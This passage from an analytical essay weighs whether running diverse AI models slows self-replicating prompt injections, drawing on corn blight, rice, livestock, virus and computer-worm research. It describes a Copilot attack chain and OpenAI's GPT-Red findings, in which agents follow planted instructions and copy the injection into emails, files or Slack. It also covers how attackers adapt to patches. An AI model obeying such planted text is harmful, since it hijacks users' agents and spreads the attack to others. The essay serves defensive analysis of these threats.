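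The Hacker News points out that every hop requires someone to use Copilot to draft or edit a document, and that Måløy's disclosure reports no real attacks. But the user doesn't have to choose the infected file. In one test, Copilot searched the user's cloud storage and selected the malicious file, even though it was outside the folder with the other sources. A search feature like this could give a document many more contacts than its author would expect.

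The case also shows how quickly one version can follow another. Microsoft adopted GPT-5.5 as a fix, and within a day Måløy was testing its successor. Copilot users may well have been running different versions during those months, but this gave little protection against someone who adapted the attack to each version.

### OpenAI's training against self-replicating prompts

An update is more likely to help against an attack if the developer has trained the new version to resist it. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trains to find weaknesses in its other models. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) explains that GPT-Red earns rewards when an attack works, while the defending models earn rewards for resisting and still completing their tasks. OpenAI has used GPT-Red's attacks to train every release since GPT-5.3.

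Newer models resist these attacks much better. One method GPT-Red discovered fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time but fools GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. However, a replicator usually arrives indirectly, and for indirect injections Help Net Security reports only that the newest model scores above 97% on several benchmarks. A failure rate just under 3% would be below the 4% transfer rate a replicator needs in the example with five families and fast cleaning, but well above what it needs when cleaning is slow.

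Måløy's success on GPT-5.6 is compatible with these results. A benchmark averages results over many attacks, whereas he needed only one that worked in a particular product, and he could keep revising it. GPT-5.6 was also trained against GPT-Red, so its resistance to GPT-Red's attacks may overstate its resistance to a person who tries different ones.

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had found prompt injections that copy themselves. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) dates the finding to 27 June, 90 days earlier. In simulated tasks, agents carried out an attacker's request and also copied the injection into an email, a file or a Slack message. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations. Its examples show one agent making a copy but not a second agent becoming infected, so they are weaker evidence of spread than Måløy's two-step chain.

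The published examples also provide almost no evidence about host range. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) reports that the email and file attacks came from an attacker based on GPT-5.4-mini and worked on a model with the same base, while the Slack attack came from GPT-5.5 and worked on GPT-5.5. According to CBINEWS's translation of OpenAI's description, copying was an explicit goal of the attacker's training, so the examples are not evidence that self-replicating prompts appear when nobody is looking for them.

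OpenAI now includes self-copying among GPT-Red's goals and expects future models to resist it better. Training against self-copying could work more broadly than blocking particular wordings, since the general warning that Papadopoulos and colleagues gave Haiku also protected it against newly evolved texts. But office assistants legitimately quote emails and reuse passages from documents, so training has to teach models to recognise which copying serves the user. CBINEWS speculates that training might instead make models conceal the copying, but offers no evidence.

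Even if the training works, it will protect only agents that run OpenAI's newer models. How much that slows a replicator depends on which model family it infects most easily. Consider a fixed text that infects 84% of the agents it meets in one of five equally common families and 10% in each of the others. With five contacts per cycle and cleaning after one cycle, its R0 is 1.24. Making one of the four less susceptible families immune lowers R0 to 1.14, and the replicator keeps spreading. If the most susceptible family becomes immune instead, R0 falls to 0.4 and the replicator dies out.

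## What crops, livestock and computer networks show about monoculture

Nobody has measured how much a mix of language models slows a self-replicating prompt, so the case for using diverse models rests largely on an analogy with farming. Plant pathologists have spent decades growing uniform and mixed crops under the same conditions and comparing the damage. Other researchers have studied the question in animals, viruses and computer networks.

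### The 1970 corn blight

Southern corn leaf blight was a minor fungal disease in the United States until 1969, according to Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem*. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024) estimates that it destroyed about 16% of the national corn crop in 1970, a loss of about $8 billion in today's money. Bruns's *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (2017) puts the loss at 15%. AgWeb's *When the Corn Died* gives 25%, well above the other estimates.

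Most of the crop, commonly estimated at about 85%, had Texas cytoplasm. Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus, and corn inherits it from the mother plant. Texas cytoplasm keeps a plant from making working pollen, so seed companies could produce hybrids without paying workers to pull off the male flowers. A new strain of the fungus, race T, made a toxin that badly damaged these plants. Geneticists later traced the sterility and the sensitivity to the toxin to the same protein. An agent's readiness to act on text may be similar, because it makes the agent both useful and vulnerable to replicators. The parallel is loose, though, since some models resist replicators much better than others and are still useful.

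The plant pathologist Art Hooker, quoted by AgWeb, noted in spring 1970 that seed companies used many different inbred lines, so their corn hybrids varied genetically. That variety gave no protection because the hybrids shared the one trait the fungus needed. Researchers in Wisconsin had already seen the same pattern with yellow leaf blight, another fungal disease. University of Wisconsin's *Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn* (2025) describes their field test of inbred lines that were genetically identical except for their cytoplasm. Only the lines with Texas cytoplasm were susceptible. Five brands of AI agent that all run one model could likewise share a vulnerability despite their other differences.

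Pataky, a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, attributes this unplanned monoculture to a series of technical changes, each of which solved a particular production problem. According to North Dakota State University's *Maternal Inheritance and Maternal Effects*, moving away from it meant that workers had to remove the male flowers from the replacement seed stocks by hand, and the resulting hybrids performed less well. But the epidemic lasted only one year. Farmers buy new hybrid seed every season, so they could replace the susceptible plants quickly. Companies that host their own AI models could switch models at least as fast.

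### Rice varieties planted together

In the best-known field test of mixing crop varieties, Zhu and colleagues worked with farmers in Yunnan, China, who planted mixed varieties in every rice field in five townships in 1998 and ten in 1999 (*Genetic diversity and disease control in rice*, 2000). When varieties susceptible to rice blast, a fungal disease, grew among resistant ones, their blast was 94% less severe and their yields were 89% higher than in single-variety control plots. The scale matters because spores from neighbouring single-variety fields could reach a small mixed plot and hide much of the benefit.

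Less disease may not explain all of the extra yield. In its summary of the experiment, ECHOcommunity says the susceptible varieties were taller and may have caught more light in the mixed fields. It also says some of the combinations Zhu and colleagues identified did not control blast. Mixing was practical because farmers harvested by hand and could easily separate the two kinds of grain.

The 94% figure compares susceptible rice grown in a mixture with the same rice grown alone. The experiment shows that resistant neighbours can protect susceptible plants, which is useful if farmers want to grow the susceptible variety anyway. It does not show that a mixture has less disease than the best single variety, because a field of only resistant rice would presumably have had little blast too. Like those farmers, an organisation might need a susceptible model for some tasks, because it is cheaper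 or better at them. Running resistant models everywhere else could then protect the agents that use it.

### Fewer catastrophes in mixed herds

Farmers and operators often do not know in advance which variety or model will be susceptible. Research on livestock separates the number of epidemics from the risk of a very bad one. In *The contribution of genetic diversity to the spread of infectious diseases*, Springbett, MacKenzie and colleagues (2003) simulated epidemics in populations with one, a few or many genotypes for disease resistance. Greater diversity did not change the expected R0, but it affected how much R0 varied. Diverse populations were less likely to avoid an epidemic altogether, but they had more minor epidemics and fewer major ones. When a major epidemic occurred, fewer animals died.

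Formulas from Bishop and MacKenzie (2003), in *Genetic management strategies for controlling infectious diseases in livestock populations*, help to show how this can happen. When one infected animal arrives, the chance that it infects no others is

1 / (R0 + 1).

If R0 is above 1, the chance of a minor epidemic that dies out on its own is also 1 / (R0 + 1), and the chance of a major one is

(R0 − 1) / (R0 + 1).

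Suppose a replicator has an R0 of 3 among agents that all run model A and cannot infect agents that run model B, but nobody knows this yet. Each organisation could pick one of the two models at random, or run an even mix of both, in which the replicator's R0 would be 1.5. The table shows the average outcome when one infected agent contacts an organisation. The last row uses the standard epidemic formula and assumes that no agent can be infected twice.

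| Outcome | One model per organisation | Even mix in every organisation |
|---|---|---|
| No spread | 62.5% | 40% |
| Minor outbreak | 12.5% | 40% |
| Major outbreak | 25% | 20% |
| Share of agents infected in a major outbreak | 94% | 29% |

Mixing models makes some spread more likely, but it makes a major outbreak slightly less likely and much smaller. Mixing is useful when the operator doesn't know which model is most resistant. An operator who knew that model B was immune would do better to run only model B. Bishop and MacKenzie make the same point about herds, where the risk is lowest if every animal has the most resistant genotype.

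They also calculated what happens if breeders misjudge how easily a disease spreads among the animals. Breeders might include just enough fully resistant animals to bring the herd's estimated R0 down to 1. If the disease spreads twice as well among the susceptible animals as they estimated, the herd's R0 is actually 2, and one infected animal has a one in three chance of starting a major epidemic. An equally large error about partly resistant animals does less harm. Anyone who designs a mix of models should therefore measure spread among the susceptible models most carefully and expect attackers to improve on the texts used in the tests.

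These models assume that some animals are more resistant than others, which may not hold for a new disease. *Understanding the relative risks of zoonosis emergence under contrasting approaches* cautions that all breeds are likely to be highly susceptible to a novel infection, and that most evidence for the benefits of livestock diversity comes from established diseases. Most AI models might also be susceptible at first to a new type of replicator that no developer has trained against.

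### Where diversity had no effect

Single cases such as the corn blight may be famous because they were extreme. *Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?* (Gibson and Nguyen, 2020) combined 102 studies, counting viruses, bacteria and fungi as parasites.

| Setting | Studies | Parasitism in more diverse populations |
|---|---|---|
| Crop experiments | 55 | 42% to 51% lower, depending on how the results are averaged |
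| Experiments on other hosts | 24 | 18% lower |
| Surveys of wild populations | 22 | No consistent difference |

The true reduction in disease in non-crop experiments could be anywhere from 1% to about 30%. Gibson and Nguyen call the crop result a best case. In 54 of the 55 crop studies, researchers already knew how resistant each variety was, so their mixtures combined plants that differed in resistance. In 22 of 25 non-crop studies, researchers assembled the mixtures without knowing this. Crop mixtures with unequal proportions of each variety reduced disease more than equal mixtures, and over half of the unequal mixtures contained mostly resistant plants. Part of the benefit in crops may therefore come from adding resistant plants rather than from diversity itself.

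Picking five models from five developers without testing them against replicators is closer to the non-crop experiments. The models might differ in many ways that don't affect whether they pass a replicator on. Testing them first would let the operator choose models with different weaknesses.

Some wild populations had much less parasitism where hosts were diverse, and others had much more. Gibson and Nguyen suggest that both patterns can arise even if diversity always protects hosts. Parasites that attack the most common type of host give rare types an advantage, so heavily parasitised populations may become more diverse over time. A survey of organisations that run agents could be misleading in a similar way, because organisations might add models in response to attacks, or use many models because they are large and have many agents for a replicator to reach.

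Reviews conflict on whether diversity helps against parasites with a broad host range. Ekroth, Rafaluk-Mohr and King (2019), in *Host genetic diversity limits parasite success beyond agricultural systems*, found that diversity protected hosts whatever the parasite's host range. Paplauskas (2026), in *Conventional Wisdom Revised in Terms of a Diversity‐Uncertainty Model*, combined their data with Gibson and Nguyen's to get 211 comparisons in animals and bacteria. Diversity reduced the success of parasites that infect a single species by 0.54 to 0.76 standard deviations. For parasites that infect several species, the reduction was 0.23 to 0.42, and neither figure differed significantly from zero. The later analysis is probably the better guide, because it had about three times as many comparisons and the difference between the two groups of parasites was significant. It suggests that model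 diversity would protect less against a prompt that can replicate in many different models, though it might still help somewhat.

Paplauskas also tested whether diversity makes outcomes less variable, as one would expect if mixed populations avoid both extremes, and found no such effect across all the data. Among single-host parasites, diversity tended to lower variability when the parasites were themselves genetically uniform and raise it when they were diverse. But nearly all the comparisons with uniform parasites came from laboratories and most of those with diverse parasites came from the field, so the setting could explain the difference. The reduced risk of catastrophe in the livestock model therefore has much less experimental support than the lower average.

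The diversity of the attackers may matter as much as that of the hosts. Ganz and Ebert exposed water fleas to parasites and found that host diversity limited infection only if the parasites were diverse too. A uniform population may happen to resist a single strain, but if many strains are circulating, one of them will probably be able to infect it. Similarly, agents that all run one model might resist the only replicator in circulation, but they would be unlikely to resist every replicator once attackers had released many different ones.

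### What limits the host range of a virus

A virus usually has to attach to a particular molecule on a cell's surface, called a receptor, to enter the cell. The original strain of SARS-CoV-2 could not infect ordinary laboratory mice because it attached poorly to the mouse version of its receptor. Small changes to the protein that the virus uses to attach allowed some later variants to infect them. Once inside a cell, a virus still has to evade the cell's defences and copy itself using the cell's machinery.

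Every language model can read text, so an ordinary text replicator faces no close equivalent of a missing receptor. Each vision-language model's projector, however, is something like a receptor barrier to optimised images.

Related hosts tend to have similar receptors and defences, so viruses move between them more easily. In *Host Phylogeny Constrains Cross-Species Emergence and Establishment of Rabies Virus in Bats*, Streicker and colleagues (2010) found that rabies crossed more often between closely related North American bat species than between distant ones. Soft prompts also transferred better between related language models.

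Many biologists also expect a generalist virus to be at a disadvantage, because a change that helps it in one host may harm it in another. Turner and Elena (2000) tested this in *Cost of Host Radiation in an RNA Virus*. They grew an animal virus for 100 generations on its original hamster cells, on human or dog cells alone, or on a supply that switched between human and dog cells. Virus grown on only one of the new cell types tended to do worse on the other, but virus exposed to both improved on both. All the viruses that adapted to new cells became less competitive on hamster cells, which they no longer encountered.

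Nested host ranges seem to be common among the viruses of bacteria. *Statistical Structure of Host–Phage Interactions* (Flores and colleagues, 2011) combined 38 studies with almost 12,000 infection tests in total. The networks were typically nested, and most were not modular.

Flores and colleagues warned that most of these studies had compared closely related bacteria, and that separate modules might appear among more distant ones. Two years later, Flores, Valverde and Weitz found such modules, some of which were nested internally, in a network of 215 types of phage and 286 types of bacteria from the Atlantic Ocean. For language models, too, the pattern may depend on how wide a range is compared. The competition replays of prompt injections, which came close to a nested pattern, compared general-purpose chat models trained for similar work. Models with very different designs or training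 could still form separate modules, but few agents run on such models today.

### Boom and bust in resistant crops

Plant pathologists use the term "boom and bust" for a common sequence of events. Breeders release a variety with a single strong resistance gene, and farmers adopt it widely because it stays healthy. Any mutant of the pathogen that overcomes the gene can then infect a huge number of plants that other strains cannot. The mutant multiplies, the variety fails across a region, and breeders release another variety with a different gene.

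Model updates could follow the same cycle. If a new version resists the known replicators, more agents will move to it, and an attacker gains more by finding a text that works on it. The cycle could also be much faster than in crops, because an attacker does not have to wait for a mutation. Within six days of Microsoft's first fix to Copilot in Word, Måløy found a version of his attack that worked again.

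Crop breeders may be able to reuse a resistance gene that has stopped working. When farmers stop planting a variety that carries the gene, strains that can overcome it may become rarer, because that ability can be a burden where it is no longer needed. Model developers lack this advantage, because an attacker can keep an old self-replicating prompt indefinitely without any such burden. If a later model loses some resistance that its predecessor had, prompts that stopped working years earlier could start spreading immediately.

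A new source of resistance can also create a new weakness. In the 1940s, many US farmers planted oats bred with crown rust resistance from a variety called Victoria. A previously unknown fungus attacked the plants that carried this resistance and caused severe losses. An update that makes a model better at ignoring one kind of planted instruction could make it more likely to follow another kind, such as text that looks like a security notice. This is only a possibility, but it is a reason to test each new version against self-replicating prompts in general, not just the ones that led to the update.

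Bishop and MacKenzie describe two ways to make resistance last longer. In the first, different animals rely on different resistance genes, so a mutant that overcomes one gene can infect only some of the herd. In the second, every animal has two forms of resistance, so a pathogen needs two mutations at nearly the same time. The corresponding choices for agents are to run several models, or to give each agent two independent defences, such as a resistant model and software that stops it from changing its own settings. The second approach could protect a population that runs a single model. It offers less protection against a deliberate attacker than against chance mutations, because an attacker can work out how to defeat each defence separately and then combine the methods.

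They also point out that minor epidemics give a pathogen time to adapt. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' longer chains, agents produced some variants that spread better than the original text. Reducing R0 to slightly below 1 may therefore not be enough, since each small outbreak gives the replicator another chance to change.

### The Windows monoculture

In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer and colleagues (2003) warned that computing had become a monoculture. Nearly all personal computers ran Microsoft's operating systems, they argued, so a single flaw could expose most of the world's machines at once. They urged governments and critical industries not to depend on one system, and suggested that capping any operating system's share at 50% would remove the risk.

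A 50% limit would probably be too loose for replicators. In the earlier example, R0 was still 2.1 with half of the agents immune, so a specialist could cause a large outbreak among the other half.

Rare software can suffer outbreaks too. *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004) describes a worm that could infect only computers running certain security products from one company. It reached about 12,000 machines, most of them within 45 minutes. Witty spread widely because each infected machine sent copies to a vast number of random internet addresses, enough to hit even extremely scarce targets. A replicator on email or a file-sharing service has far fewer contacts, but one that could post to a busy public forum might come closer to Witty's reach.

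Birman and Schneider (2009) argued in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* that the usual warnings about monoculture oversimplify the problem. Many attacks exploit badly configured computers, and administrators who look after only one system can learn to configure it well. They favoured a monoculture combined with automated diversity, in which software varies details of each copy, such as where a program keeps its data in memory. An attack that depends on those details then fails on most machines, but users still see the same product and staff maintain only one system.

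Automated diversity may not carry over well to language models. Operators could give each agent a slightly different system prompt or a secret marker around untrusted text. This might stop a replicator that depends on exact wording, such as one with an optimised suffix. A replicator written in plain language still works despite small changes, and giving agents a detailed fictional personality did not protect them in Papadopoulos and colleagues' tests. Nobody seems to have tested random variation of this kind against a replicator.

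Running several systems costs money and creates risks. Staff have to learn, update and test each system, and an organisation that has chosen the best one for its purposes must use a worse one for part of its work. An attacker also has more systems in which to find a flaw. Suppose an attack has an independent 10% chance of working on each model. If an organisation runs all its agents on one model, there is a 10% chance that all of them are vulnerable. If it spreads them across five models, there is a 41% chance that at least one model is vulnerable, but only a 0.001% chance that all five are.

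Diversity is therefore a poor defence if one compromised agent can do serious harm, for example by sending out passwords. It is more useful if the harm comes from many infected agents. Real attacks are not independent across models, so the benefit would be smaller than in this example.

### How prompts differ from pathogens

Race T of the corn fungus arose through chance mutation, whereas people or language models write self-replicating prompts and can test them on many host models before releasing one. A seed seller can hope that no fungus happens to overcome two unrelated kinds of resistance, but an operator has to assume that someone will try to write a prompt that does, perhaps by starting with a resistant model, as the *Mind Viruses* results suggest.

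An attacker can reach different hosts by combining attacks that each work on only some of them. The Morris worm of 1988, after which Morris II is named, carried separate versions of its main program for two types of computer. A prompt could likewise contain several attacks, each meant for a different model. These attacks may interfere with one another, as the suffixes that Zou and colleagues joined together seemed to do on some models.

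AI models may also be more alike than biological hosts are. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, and some train on the output of other models. They all want agents that understand ordinary language and carry out reasonable requests. Rice varieties also share ancestry, but farmers can choose ones with known differences in resistance to a particular disease. Model developers publish few results on prompt replication, so operators currently have little basis for choosing models this way.

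A company can change the model behind millions of agents in a day, which no farmer can do with plants already in the field. A good update could therefore stop an outbreak faster than farmers could stop a crop epidemic. But a sudden update would also bring any new problems to every user at once, while new crop varieties usually spread over several years, which gives farmers time to notice them.

The least certain part of the analogy is whether a text that works on many models must work less well on each of them. If so, diversity would slow even a replicator designed for a mixed population. The joined suffixes are weak evidence for this tradeoff. The replayed prompt injections seem to be evidence against it, since the attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 also worked fairly often on every other model.

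Being a generalist may limit prompts less than it limits viruses. A generalist virus can be outcompeted by a specialist that grows faster in the same host. But two self-replicating prompts can exist in the same agent's files without competing in any obvious way, so one that works moderately well on many models could persist alongside better specialists. Generalist prompts might instead be copied less reliably, because including instructions for several models makes a text longer and gives an agent more to leave out or reword. To measure any disadvantage, researchers could develop some prompts on a single model and others on five, with the same search effort, and compare how well both kinds complete the whole cycle on the model used alone.
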